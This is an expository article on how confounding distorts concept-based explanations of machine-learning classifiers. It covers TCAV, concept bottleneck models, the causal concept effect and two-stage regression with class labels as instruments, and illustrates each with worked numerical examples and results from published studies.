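# Correcting concept-based explanations for confounding: the regular two-step procedure and its alternatives

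## Concept explanations and what confounds them

A concept-based explanation describes what a machine-learning classifier relies on, using concepts that people use, such as stripes, a green back or a patient's age, instead of pixels or single words. Such explanations can be confounded, meaning that they attribute a prediction to a concept because it tends to appear alongside whatever the classifier actually responds to.

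Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, imagine a classifier that recognises bicycles. The presence of cars and bicycles in its training photographs has a correlation of 0.8, but the photographs are varied enough for the classifier to have learned to ignore the cars. Editing the cars out of the bicycle pictures would leave the score for "bicycle" virtually unchanged, yet many explanation methods would still name "car" as a reason for the classification. Real networks can also ignore a correlated concept. The researchers trained one to tell horizontal from vertical bars, and it ignored colour even when 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green.

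### Activations, concept labels and concept directions

A neural network computes its output in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations. A layer with m activations maps each input to a point in an m-dimensional space. Inputs that share a property often land in the same part of that space, so researchers can look for human concepts in a network even if it wasn't trained to recognise them.

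The search needs concept labels, which record whether, or how strongly, the concept is present in each example. Sometimes annotators label a whole dataset. CUB-200-2011, which is used throughout this literature, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph is annotated for 312 attributes, such as "has back color: green", along with the annotator's certainty. Users can also collect examples of a concept themselves. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, defined some of their concepts with about 30 images from a search engine.

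One can estimate a concept direction from such examples. This is a vector in activation space meant to point from inputs without the concept to inputs with it. Kim and colleagues feed photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs through the network, record the activations at one layer, and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector (CAV) is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points toward the striped side. Their test, TCAV, reports the share of a class's inputs, such as zebras, for which a small step along the CAV raises the class score. The linear classifier will use any difference between the two groups of photographs, including differences the user didn't intend. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because chief executives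 wear suits.

While a CAV describes an existing network, a concept bottleneck model (CBM) has concepts built in from the start. In the version from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), one part of the model, g, maps the input x to a list of predicted concept values ĉ = g(x), and a second part, f, predicts the label from that list alone, so the whole model is f(g(x)). For knee x-rays, the concepts are ten clinical variables, such as joint space narrowing and bone spurs, and the label is the severity of osteoarthritis. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an imaging artefact can overwrite its value and see how the predicted severity changes.

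Both approaches learn to recognise the concept from the input and then relate it to the prediction. In *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, Bahadori and Heckerman (2020) use the term "regular two-step procedure" for the version that does not correct for confounding.

### Three sources of confounding

A confounder is a variable that influences both the concept (or its annotation) and other parts of the input, making them correlated. These correlations enter concept explanations in three ways. In the graphs below, an arrow means "influences".

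Annotators sometimes record the surroundings of an object in place of the object. One CUB photograph shows a Pelagic Cormorant in greenish light, with reflections, and the annotator marked its back and its upper tail as definitely green, a score of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages for the species are 0.12 and 0.07. In photographs of Ivory Gulls the annotators could not judge the colour of the back at all, which produced a score of 0.5 for "green" against a species average of 0.06. The graph that Bahadori and Heckerman propose for this situation contains an unobserved context and a "debiased" concept, the part of the annotation that the context did not put there:

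```
species → debiased concept → photograph
          debiased concept → annotation
          context → photograph
          context → annotation
```

Because the context shapes both the photograph and the annotation, a network trained to predict one from the other learns to detect green light along with green feathers. As evidence of this confounding, Bahadori and Heckerman compared how well the photograph and the species each predict the annotations. The photograph did better for 112 of the 312 attributes, and the ten attributes with the widest gap all concerned colour. This suggests confounding but doesn't prove it. As Bahadori and Heckerman acknowledge, random annotation noise would also weaken the link between annotation and species. So would real differences between birds of one species, such as those between males and females, which the graph doesn't represent separately.

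Concepts can also occur together, even when every annotation is correct. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, beards and neckties often appear in the same pictures because both appear on men. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) uses this pair to show that correlated concepts have similar CAVs, so moving along the "beard" vector also moves partly towards neckties.

```
being a man → beard   → image → classifier output
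being a man → necktie → image
```

*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) gives an example of how confounding can make an explanation wrong. A classifier responds only to whether an animal is black or white, and in the data 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. The vectors for "cat" and "white" may then lie close together, and TCAV may report that "cat" matters to the classifier even though the classifier doesn't use it.

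The remaining way confounding can arise is through the class label. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that reads patient records from several hospitals and predicts a diagnosis. The hospitals differ in how common the condition is and in how their staff write, including the boilerplate at the top of a record. Writing style therefore predicts the diagnosis in the training data, although it is medically irrelevant.

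```
hospital → diagnosis     → record → classifier output
hospital → writing style → record
```

A correlation with the label is harder to handle than the other two because it makes the concept useful for prediction, so the classifier may learn to use it. In the hospital example, the classifier put weight on formatting markers and lost accuracy at new sites, so an explanation that named formatting would be right. An explanation that named cars in the bicycle example would be wrong, because the classifier did not learn to use them. The training correlations are similar in the two cases, so no method that uses only those correlations can distinguish them.

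Some preparation of the data makes the problem worse. To clean up the noisy bird annotations, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows are annotated as having black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". This removes errors in individual annotations, but it also makes the concept a fixed function of the class. Feder and colleagues list positivity as a requirement for causal inference, meaning that each kind of case must have some chance of occurring both with and without the property under study. After the vote, every crow in the data has the "black wings" label, so comparisons within the species are impossible.

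Real datasets can contain all of these correlations together, and a correction for one may depend on the absence of another. Bahadori and Heckerman's method relies on their assumption that context and species are independent. Bird photographs can easily violate this assumption, because seabirds are photographed over water and woodland birds among leaves.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues proposed to measure what the editing of the bicycle pictures measures. For a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), an input X and a classifier f, the causal concept effect is

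CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C=1)] − E[f(X) | do(C=0)]

where E stands for the average over inputs. Statisticians know the same quantity as the average treatment effect, with the concept in the role of the drug and the classifier's output in the role of the patient's recovery. The plain difference of conditional means, which Goyal and colleagues use as a baseline, looks almost identical:

E[f(X) | C=1] − E[f(X) | C=0]

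Conditioning on C=1 means selecting the inputs in which the concept is present, and these inputs also contain whatever usually accompanies it. The expression do(C=1), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means changing the process that generates the inputs so that the concept is set to "present" in every input, whatever value it would otherwise have had, while the rest of the process runs as before.

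In an invented set of 1,000 photographs, 450 contain a car and a bicycle, 50 only a bicycle, 50 only a car, and 450 neither. The correlation between cars and bicycles is 0.8, as in the original case. A classifier that detects bicycles perfectly and ignores cars outputs 1 for a bicycle and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 450/500 = 0.9 on the photographs with cars and 50/500 = 0.1 on those without, so the conditional difference is 0.8. Its average output over all 1,000 photographs is 0.5 whether a car is pasted into every photograph that lacks one or every car is removed, so the causal concept effect is 0. For a second classifier that detects cars perfectly and ignores bicycles, both the conditional difference and the causal effect would be 1. The conditional differences of the two classifiers are similar, 0.8 and 1, even though the classifiers detect different objects.

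For an individual input, the corresponding quantity is the individual causal concept effect, which is the model's output on the counterfactual minus its output on the original. A counterfactual is the version of the input that would have arisen had one concept been different. Individual effects matter because opposite ones can cancel, so the average can be zero even when the concept affects the output for some inputs.

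In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. A classifier is easier to study because one can run it on any number of versions of an input and inspect how it gets from input to output. The hard part is producing those versions. Deleting a car from a photograph is feasible. But to find the effect of "male" on a classifier for doctors, another example from Goyal and colleagues, one would have to replace each male doctor with a woman in the same clothes and position. They also don't expect the usual statistical adjustments to correct the estimate, because nobody can list all the confounders behind natural images.

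The definition also leaves the user to decide how the concept changes and what happens to the other concepts. Pasting a fixed picture of a car into a street scene is a different intervention from having a car drive through it, so the measured effect depends on the chosen process as well as on the classifier. Goyal and colleagues hold the other concepts fixed, but they note that this may be impossible when concepts exclude each other, since a scene cannot become night and stay day. Other work allows concepts to cause one another. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) places a causal graph over the concepts, which then produce the input together with unknown factors. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) let a change in one concept pass to the concepts it influences before a language model writes the new text. If education influences work experience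 in a model of job applications, for example, changing a candidate's education also changes the experience on the CV, and the measured effect includes both changes. Holding experience fixed leaves only the direct effect of education. Neither convention is wrong, but their scores are not comparable.

### Two goals that look like one

Researchers studying confounded concepts have two aims, which they often don't separate. The first is to recover the true concept in the data, such as whether a bird has a green back, regardless of how the light affected the annotator's label. The second is to recover what the classifier uses. Bahadori and Heckerman address the first aim when they test their method on synthetic data by measuring how closely the estimated concepts match the true ones. The causal concept effect addresses the second.

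*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a method describes the data correctly but gives a misleading account of the classifier. Rane and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs of skin lesions, then tested it on photographs into which they had inserted a picture of a microscope lens. No training image contained the lens. Over nine versions of the test data, they raised the correlation between the lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94 by varying how often the lens appeared in melanoma images. They then applied a linear probe, a linear model that predicts a concept from the network's activations. The probe is right to find the lens, since it is in the pictures and the network's early layers carry information about it. But in the last two layers, the probe's score for the lens rose with the correlation, up to 12% of the total importance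 over all concepts and classes, even though the classifier could not have learned to associate the lens with melanoma. This is probably because late layers represent melanoma well, so the probe can predict the lens from melanoma when the two occur together. Rane and colleagues' own method, which credits each concept only with what the other concepts and the class do not explain better, gave the lens less than 1% in those layers.

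Pasting a lens over a lesion could change the output of a network trained without any images of lenses, for instance by hiding part of the lesion, so the causal concept effect need not be exactly zero. But such a network cannot have learned a shortcut from lens to melanoma, and an auditor would interpret the probe's score as a sign of that shortcut.

The aims can also conflict. If a bird classifier recognises cormorants by the green light on the water, removing that light's influence from a "green back" concept makes the concept describe the birds more accurately but explain the classifier less well. A user looking for shortcuts needs the explanation to show the light's influence and label it correctly.

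Concept bottleneck models bring the aims closer together because the final prediction uses only the predicted concepts, so the effect of overwriting a predicted value can be measured exactly. Koh and colleagues stress, however, that they intervene on the value inside the model and "not on that concept in reality". In their example, swelling may predict arthritis well without causing it. Inducing swelling in a patient would not give the patient arthritis, but correcting the model's value for swelling can still improve its prediction. Confounding in the first step of the procedure can affect whether that value responds to swelling in the x-ray or to something that accompanies swelling.

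### Adversarial and structural corrections

Proposed remedies often carry one of two labels, both of which have other meanings in related work. The first, adversarial correction, uses a second network that tries to predict a chosen concept from a representation, and training adjusts the representation until that network fails. Feder and colleagues describe a version for text that trains a language model to "forget" one concept while controlling for the concepts confounded with it. This differs from adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to make a classifier err.

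A structural correction starts from a structural causal model, a set of equations that state how each variable arises from its causes and from independent noise. The correction is derived from these equations, so it is only as good as they are. Two-stage regression is structural because it relies on a graph in which the class label influences the concept but has no connection with the confounder. Toker and colleagues' counterfactuals are also structural. They set a concept to a new value, keep all the noise terms the same, and compute what follows. Linear erasure, orthogonality constraints and matching need neither an opposing network nor a full set of causal equations, but whether their scores can be interpreted causally still depends on how the data arose.

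## The regular two-step procedure and how it goes wrong

The regular procedure has two forms, concept bottlenecks for new models and TCAV for existing classifiers. In both, the first step finds whatever in the input best predicts the concept labels, and the second step treats the result as the concept itself.

### Training a concept bottleneck model

Each training example consists of an input xᵢ, its concept labels cᵢ and its class label yᵢ. L_C measures the error in the predicted concepts, and L_Y measures the error in the predicted class label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of fitting the concept predictor g and the label predictor f.

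Independent training fits the two parts separately, and f learns from the annotated concepts:

```
g = argmin Σ L_C(g(xᵢ), cᵢ)
f = argmin Σ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)
```

Sequential training fits g in the same way, but f then learns from the concepts that g predicts:

```
f = argmin Σ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ)
```

Joint training fits both at once, with a weight λ on the concept error:

```
(f, g) = argmin Σ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ L_C(g(xᵢ), cᵢ) ]
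```

As λ approaches 0, joint training turns into the training of an ordinary network, and as λ grows very large it approaches sequential training.

The table shows the errors that Koh and colleagues measured on knee x-rays, where the severity grade runs from 0 to 3, and on bird photographs. The x-ray columns give root mean square errors, and the bird columns give the percentage of wrong answers. The standard network was not trained on concepts, so its concept errors come from linear probes on its activations.

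| Training | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck does not hurt performance on the x-rays but lowers accuracy somewhat on the birds, where joint training recovers most of the loss. Independent training has a different weakness. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes it as a mismatch between training and use, because f learns from clean annotations but then receives noisy predictions. Training on clean annotations becomes an advantage when a person corrects the concepts. After Koh and colleagues replaced all ten predicted x-ray concepts with the radiologists' values, the independent model had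 the lowest error of the three.

Joint training can change what a concept value stands for. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) compared models that had a single concept in the bottleneck with an oracle that predicts the label from the true value of that concept. The joint model had a much lower error than the oracle, which is possible only if its "concept" also carried other information about the label. The independent and sequential models did about as well as the oracle, since their g never receives the class label during training. Koh and colleagues saw a related effect in a joint x-ray model with a λ of only 0.01, whose grades got slightly worse when they replaced its predicted concepts with the correct values.

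This leakage comes from the training objective, so a developer can avoid it by training g separately. Confounding comes from the data and affects all three variants. In the causal graph that Bahadori and Heckerman propose, the annotation is c = d + h(u), where d is the debiased concept and h(u) is what the context u adds to it. Given enough data and a squared error, a separately trained g approaches

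E[c | x] = E[d | x] + E[h(u) | x]

The second term is the part of the context's contribution that can be inferred from the input. A larger dataset gives a more precise estimate of the sum but does not remove that term. Bahadori and Heckerman confirmed this on synthetic data with known true concepts. They drew labels and contexts as independent lists of 100 random numbers and combined them linearly to produce the concepts and inputs. The regular procedure's bias did not vanish as they added examples.

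A bottleneck can still reduce the influence of a confounder that varies with the class label rather than the concept. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, with one type of place for each species. For the test they shuffled the pairing, so a species that had always appeared against the sky might now appear on grass. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, and the bottleneck models between 48.2% and 49.6%. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to concepts that species share. Black wings, for example, occur in many species and therefore against many backgrounds, which weakens their correlation with any one place. The protection was only partial, since the bottleneck models' concept error was about 7%, twice as high as on the original photographs. Some of that increase may also be because concepts are harder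 to recognize in the pasted pictures. A bottleneck would not help with a context that accompanies the concept in every species, such as greenish light that makes any back look green.

### Testing an existing classifier with TCAV

TCAV requires no retraining, and its concepts need not have been in the training data. If the linear classifier's boundary is the set of activations a where v · a + b = 0, the CAV is the vector v, scaled to length 1. For each input x of the class, Kim and colleagues compute the directional derivative of the class score h along v, which is the rate at which the score changes as the activation moves along the CAV:

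S(x) = lim (ε→0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

The TCAV score is the share of these inputs with S(x) > 0, so it does not depend on the magnitude of the derivative. Kim and colleagues mention that a measure could include the magnitude, but they chose the share of positive signs because it is easy to interpret for a whole class.

Any two sets of images yield a CAV, even if both are random, so Kim and colleagues added a significance test. They repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, each time with a new batch of random images as the non-concept examples. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold to correct for multiple tests. 0.5 is the natural baseline because a random direction v is as likely as its opposite, −v. If the score along v is 0.8, the score along −v is 0.2 (assuming no derivative is exactly zero), and the two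 average to 0.5. Yeh and colleagues describe a variant that compares the concept's scores with those of "concepts" made from random images.

The test removes some spurious results. In one layer of GoogLeNet, a widely used image classifier, the test rejected "dotted", which had a high score for zebras. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" consistently ranked as the most important concept for zebras.

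### A worked example with two activations

A small example shows how a concept that a classifier does not use can obtain the highest possible score. Suppose a layer has only two activations, s and t. The concept c and a confounder u each equal +1 or −1, with both values equally common. Their correlation is 0.8, which means that they agree in 90% of inputs. Each activation contains one of them plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5:

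```
s = c + noise
t = u + noise
```

Here the concept labels are correct, and the only problem is that c and u tend to occur together. Among inputs with the concept, the average of s is 1 and the average of t is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Among inputs without the concept, the averages are −1 and −0.8. A simple way to estimate the concept direction is to subtract one pair of averages from the other:

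(1, 0.8) − (−1, −0.8) = (2, 1.6)

Only s contains the concept, so a direction for the concept alone would run along the s-axis. The estimated direction tilts 38.7 degrees (arctan(1.6/2)) from that axis towards the confounder.

Suppose a classifier's score for some class is h = t. Its gradient is (0, 1) everywhere, so the directional derivative is 0 × 2 + 1 × 1.6 = 1.6 for every input. Scaling the direction to length 1 reduces this to 0.62 but doesn't change its sign, so the concept's TCAV score is 1.0. But switching c from −1 to +1 while holding u and the noise fixed changes s by 2 and leaves t unchanged. The classifier's output therefore doesn't change, and the causal concept effect is 0.

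Other classifiers on the same two activations receive the same score:

| Class score h | TCAV score of c | Change in h when c alone goes from −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|
| s | 1.0 | +2 |
| t | 1.0 | 0 |
| t − 0.5s | 1.0 | −1 |

For h = t − 0.5s, the concept lowers the class score, but a step along the estimated direction raises it because the gain through t (1.6) exceeds the loss through s (1). So a TCAV score of 1.0 can occur whether the concept's effect is positive, zero or negative.

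In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in trained networks. They generated images of coloured, textured shapes and trained networks to recognise classes such as "striped triangles", which depend only on stripes and shape. When every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores for that class across several layers. When they changed the data so that triangles were the only red shapes, "red" also had a high score.

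Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably did not use red, because it classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly. This result shows that the network did not require red, since triangles of other colours also occurred. It is weaker evidence that the network ignored red entirely. The network could have treated red as slight extra evidence for a triangle, which would be reasonable to learn from data in which everything red is a triangle. The worked example does not have this uncertainty because its classifier is known exactly.

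### Why the significance test does not catch it

The test checks whether the scores would differ if the direction were random. In the worked example, the estimated direction is far from random and is wrong in the same way every time.

Suppose an analyst draws 50 new concept examples and 50 new non-concept examples in each of 500 runs. The t-component of the estimated direction then averages 1.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. Zero is ten standard deviations below that average, so effectively all 500 runs give the classifier h = t a score of 1.0. Directions from two random sets of inputs have a positive t-component half the time, so their scores average 0.5. The test therefore strongly rejects the hypothesis that the concept direction is random. Collecting more examples would shrink the standard deviation but leave the average at 1.6, making the wrong result even more stable.

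Recent work on the reliability of TCAV deals with sampling noise, which is a separate problem. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reports that the variance of TCAV scores falls at first as the number of random examples grows, and then often levels off. The likely reason is that some inputs have derivatives close to zero, so tiny changes in the CAV keep flipping their signs. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, trace this to the jump in the score at zero. They replace the count of positive signs with the average of

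Φ(S(x) / τ(x))

where τ(x) is the standard deviation of the derivative over repeated estimates of the CAV, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An input whose derivative is near zero now contributes about one half instead of a full vote. They also advise against the usual practice of dividing the examples among many CAVs and averaging the scores. Under their assumptions, one CAV fitted to all the examples can reproduce the expected value of that average with no larger variance.

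This is a clear improvement for borderline concepts, but it does not affect the confounded one. In the worked example, S(x)/τ(x) is 1.6/0.16, or about 10, and Φ(10) is 1 to many decimal places. Schnoor and colleagues interpret their score as the probability that the derivative along the CAV is truly positive, which it is here. The error is in treating the CAV's direction as the concept.

### Choosing the layer

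The user has to pick a layer, and the conclusion can depend on which one. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, linear classifiers recognised colours at every layer, while their accuracy for objects and people rose in the higher layers. High accuracy at a layer does not show that the rest of the network uses the concept.

Nicolson and colleagues found that a concept's scores can contradict each other across layers, even when linear classifiers detect the concept accurately. In a network that recognised solid red squares, "cross" had opposite influences at two successive layers, positive at one and negative at the other, although the classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate at all layers. In a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, "striped" appeared to matter for tigers and leopards in the penultimate layer they tested but not in earlier ones. To measure how common such contradictions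 are, they computed a consistency score that runs from 0, when the layers split evenly between positive and negative influence, to 1, when they all agree. The average was 0.84 for the synthetic images and 0.87 for ResNet-50, but 23% and 14% of the individual scores, respectively, were 0.5 or lower.

Nicolson and colleagues argue that such disagreement should be expected. A step along one layer's CAV would have the same effect as a step along another's for every input only if the part of the network between the two layers were linear, apart from a component that repeats exactly at intervals of one CAV. Real networks are unlikely to have that form. They therefore recommend testing several layers. But agreement among layers doesn't rule out confounding, because a correlation in the concept examples can tilt the CAV at every layer.

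### Choosing the concept examples

The concept examples determine what the CAV represents. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied concept-based methods to the same models with different labelled datasets and obtained very different explanations. They also found that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are meant to explain, and argued for using only concepts that are easy to learn.

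Their finding about difficulty matters for confounding because when a linear classifier cannot detect the concept well, using anything that accompanies the concept reduces its error more. In the worked example, fitting a linear classifier by least squares, instead of subtracting averages, gives a direction tilted 18 degrees toward the confounder. If the noise in s had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.5, the tilt would be 79 degrees, and the vector labelled with the concept's name would point almost straight at the confounder.

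Medical images often combine a subtle concept with an obvious confounder. Nicolson and colleagues trained a classifier to detect melanoma and estimated CAVs for clinical features, such as irregular streaks, and for possible confounders, such as a ruler or dark corners. Even with the better of two sets of non-concept examples, the linear classifiers were only 60–75% accurate for the clinical features, compared with 80–90% for the confounders.

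Kim and colleagues needed only small sets of concept images to show, for instance, that "arms" matter for the class "dumbbell". It is easy to inspect every picture in a small set for unwanted regularities, but such a set is also likely to contain some by chance. Each run of the significance test changes only the random images, so a chance regularity in the concept images is present in every run.

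### Choosing the non-concept examples

The non-concept examples usually receive less thought, although they have as much influence on the CAV. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat the CAV as a random vector whose distribution follows from the two groups of examples. If μ₁ and Σ₁ are the mean and covariance of the non-concept activations, μ₂ and Σ₂ those of the concept activations, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of examples, then the difference between the two sample averages has

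```
expected value = μ₂ − μ₁
covariance     = Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂
```

The covariance shrinks as the user adds examples, but the expected value does not depend on their number. The means of the concept and non-concept examples have equal weight in the expected value. Schnoor and colleagues call the choice of non-concept examples "rather arbitrary" and point out that earlier work had largely overlooked its influence. They also show that deliberately manipulating the CAV can raise or lower TCAV scores.

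Careless choices can do the same without any manipulation. In the worked example, suppose the analyst keeps the concept examples, with their averages of (1, 0.8), but happens to collect non-concept examples in which the confounder is always present. Their averages are (−1, 1), and the direction becomes

(1, 0.8) − (−1, 1) = (2, −0.2)

The derivative of h = t along this direction is −0.2, so the TCAV score of the concept drops from 1.0 to 0. Neither the classifier nor the concept examples have changed, and the true effect is 0 in both cases.

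Nicolson and colleagues saw this dependence in the melanoma study. When they used random skin images as non-concept examples, the linear classifiers for the clinical features were only 50–65% accurate (guessing would give 50%). Accuracy improved when they instead used images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature. This also changed what the vector represents, from "irregular streaks as opposed to a typical image" to "irregular streaks as opposed to no streaks".

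Kim and colleagues deliberately use this freedom in what they call relative CAVs. To test "striped", they choose pictures of dots and meshes as the non-concept examples, so that whatever all textured pictures have in common largely cancels out. Yeh and colleagues note that the result then shows which of several related concepts matters most, but not whether any of them matters.

### Choosing the regulariser

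Activations typically have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and a linear classifier fitted to a few dozen images needs a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression, a common choice, computes the CAV as

v = (XXᵀ/n + λI)⁻¹ Xy/√n

where the columns of X are the n activations, y contains +1 for concept examples and −1 for the others, I is the identity matrix, and λ (unrelated to the λ of joint training) sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is small, the inverse matrix takes account of correlations among the activations. When λ is large, λI dominates and, as Schnoor and colleagues show for groups of equal size, the CAV becomes proportional to the difference between the averages.

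In the worked example, the CAV before scaling is (0.61 + λ, 0.2 + 0.8λ). It tilts towards the confounder by 18 degrees without a penalty, 32 degrees for λ = 1 and 38 degrees for λ = 10, close to the 38.7 degrees of the mean difference. The TCAV score of the classifier h = t is still 1.0 in every case because the score depends only on the sign of the derivative. For a classifier that uses both activations, the penalty can reverse the result. For example, h = t − 0.5s has a score of 0 without a penalty and 1.0 with λ = 1.

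### A case where the procedure succeeds

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV in a setting where they could check the answer independently. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each one. The caption always matched the picture in one dataset, while in the others each caption had a fixed chance of being replaced by a random word. They trained four networks at different levels of caption noise, so each network could learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both. They then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to find out which it had learned to use. A network that relied on the picture should still do well, while one that relied on the caption should fail.

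The TCAV scores closely followed this measure. All four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, and all had a high score for the picture concept. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became noisier, and the picture's TCAV score rose along with the accuracy on caption-free images.

The procedure had a good chance of working here because Kim and colleagues kept the words in the caption examples but randomly shuffled all the other pixels, leaving no recognisable cab or cucumber. Captions and pictures could be perfectly correlated in the training data, but this correlation was gone in the caption examples, so the linear classifier could not use the look of a cab to recognise the word "cab". The method is not reliable in every controlled setting, since TCAV failed on the coloured bars of Goyal and colleagues.

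The examples can be separated this way because a caption occupies its own strip of the image. The same method can't separate a face from its age, because shuffling the face would also remove the signs of age. The method also works only if the network represents the two concepts separately. When Nicolson and colleagues made all triangles red and all red shapes triangular, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

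In their medical application, Kim and colleagues had neither separated concept examples nor a known answer. They studied a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. Aneurysms, which are typical of more severe grades, had a fairly high TCAV score for grade 1. This was consistent with the network's tendency to grade mild cases as moderate, and the doctor they consulted said she would want the model to give aneurysms less weight for grade 1. But aneurysms are more frequent in grade 2 than in grade 1, and other signs of moderate disease presumably are too. If the network responds to those signs instead, the aneurysm CAV could have the same high score, and reducing the weight on aneurysms would not correct the grades.

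## Two-stage regression with class labels as instruments

Two-stage regression replaces each concept annotation with the part of it that can be predicted from a third variable, the instrument. If the instrument is independent of the confounder, so is the prediction. The technique comes from causal inference. In a drug trial, for example, healthier patients may be more likely to take their tablets, so comparing those who took them with those who didn't mixes the effect of the drug with that of good health. The instrument is a coin toss, unrelated to health, that determines who is offered the tablets. The first regression predicts tablet-taking from the coin toss, and the second relates recovery to that prediction.

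Bahadori and Heckerman use the class label in place of the coin toss. Whether a photograph shows a cormorant or a gull affects how green the bird's back is but, they assume, not the lighting.

### The causal graph and its equations

Their full graph has one more arrow than the version in the first section. It runs from the label directly to the input and stands for visible features that no concept covers. With y for the label, u for the context, d for the debiased concept, c for the annotation and x for the input, the equations are:

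```
d = f₁(y) + ε_d
c = d + h(u)
x = f₂(u, d) + f₃(y) + ε_x
```

Here f₁(y) is the typical value of the concept in class y, and ε_d is an individual bird's deviation from that value. The context also affects the photograph, through f₂. The direct arrow is f₃, and ε_x is noise in the photograph.

The first two equations combine to c = f₁(y) + ε_d + h(u). Averaging over all examples with the same label gives

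E[c | y] = f₁(y) + E[ε_d] + E[h(u)] = f₁(y) + constant

The last two terms have the same average in every class because ε_d and u are independent of y. For instance, if odd lighting adds 0.05 to every species' average "green back" score, the differences between species stay correct. Subtracting the overall mean removes the constant.

### The training steps

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Predict each concept from the label alone. For classes such as species, the prediction is the average annotation within the class, and it replaces the annotation of every photograph in that class.
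2. Train a network to predict these averages from the input. Its output is a probability distribution p(d | x) over concept values.
3. Train a label predictor g on concept values from that distribution.
4. For each input, subtract from every predicted concept its mean over the dataset. The results are the debiased explanations, and they determine how the concepts rank.

In the third step, the predicted label is the average of g over all the concept values that the input leaves open:

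E[y | x] = ∫ g(d) p(d | x) dd

This can differ from applying g to the average concept value. Suppose that, given a photograph, a concept is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that g outputs 1 for values above 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The average output is 0.5, but the output at the average value of 0.5 is 0. The integral usually has no simple formula, so Bahadori and Heckerman approximate it by the Monte Carlo method, averaging over random draws. For the birds, they take 25 draws from a normal distribution centred on the output of a ResNet152, a standard image network.

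If g is linear, averaging its outputs gives the same result as applying g to the average. With continuous concepts and normally distributed errors, the algorithm therefore reduces to ordinary regressions from labels to concepts, from inputs to the class averages, and from the predicted averages to labels. The last two train a concept bottleneck sequentially, with class averages in place of annotations. The same replacement works with the other ways of training a bottleneck. Averaging annotations takes far less computation than training the network, and the averages stay on the scale of the original annotations, so people can still interpret them.

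### A worked example

Let d and u be independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. The annotation is c = d + u, and the input has two features:

```
x₁ = d + u
x₂ = u
```

Suppose first that the class determines d exactly. The regular procedure fits the best prediction of c from the features, which is x₁. This matches c perfectly, so more data cannot improve it. But the correlation between x₁ and d is only 1/√2, or about 0.71, because half of the variance of x₁ comes from the confounder.

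Two-stage regression first averages c within each class, which removes u and leaves d. The best prediction of this target is x₁ − x₂ = d, so the correlation rises to 1. With the corrected target, the network uses x₂, which the regular procedure ignored, to cancel the confounder.

The table gives the same correlations for three variations. In the last two rows, half of the variance of d is between classes and half is within them.

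| Input features | Variation of d within classes | Regular procedure | Two-stage regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | none | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| x₁ only | none | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| x₁, x₂ | half | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| x₁, x₂ and a feature equal to f₁(y) | half | 0.71 | 0.71 |

In the second row, the input isn't enough to separate d from u, so the best prediction of d is x₁/2, the regular prediction on a different scale. In the third row, the class averages omit half the variation in d, but the best prediction is (x₁ − x₂)/2, which still follows each individual's d. But in the last row, an additional feature identifies the class average directly, as the shape of a bill might identify a species. The network can then predict its target perfectly without x₁ or x₂, and it returns the class average instead of the individual's value.

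### Tests on synthetic data

Bahadori and Heckerman's synthetic data resemble the first two rows. They measured how closely the estimated concepts correlated with the part of the true concepts that the labels determine. Two-stage regression brought the estimates closer to the truth than the regular procedure did, but recovery was complete only when the labels and the contexts influenced the data in orthogonal directions.

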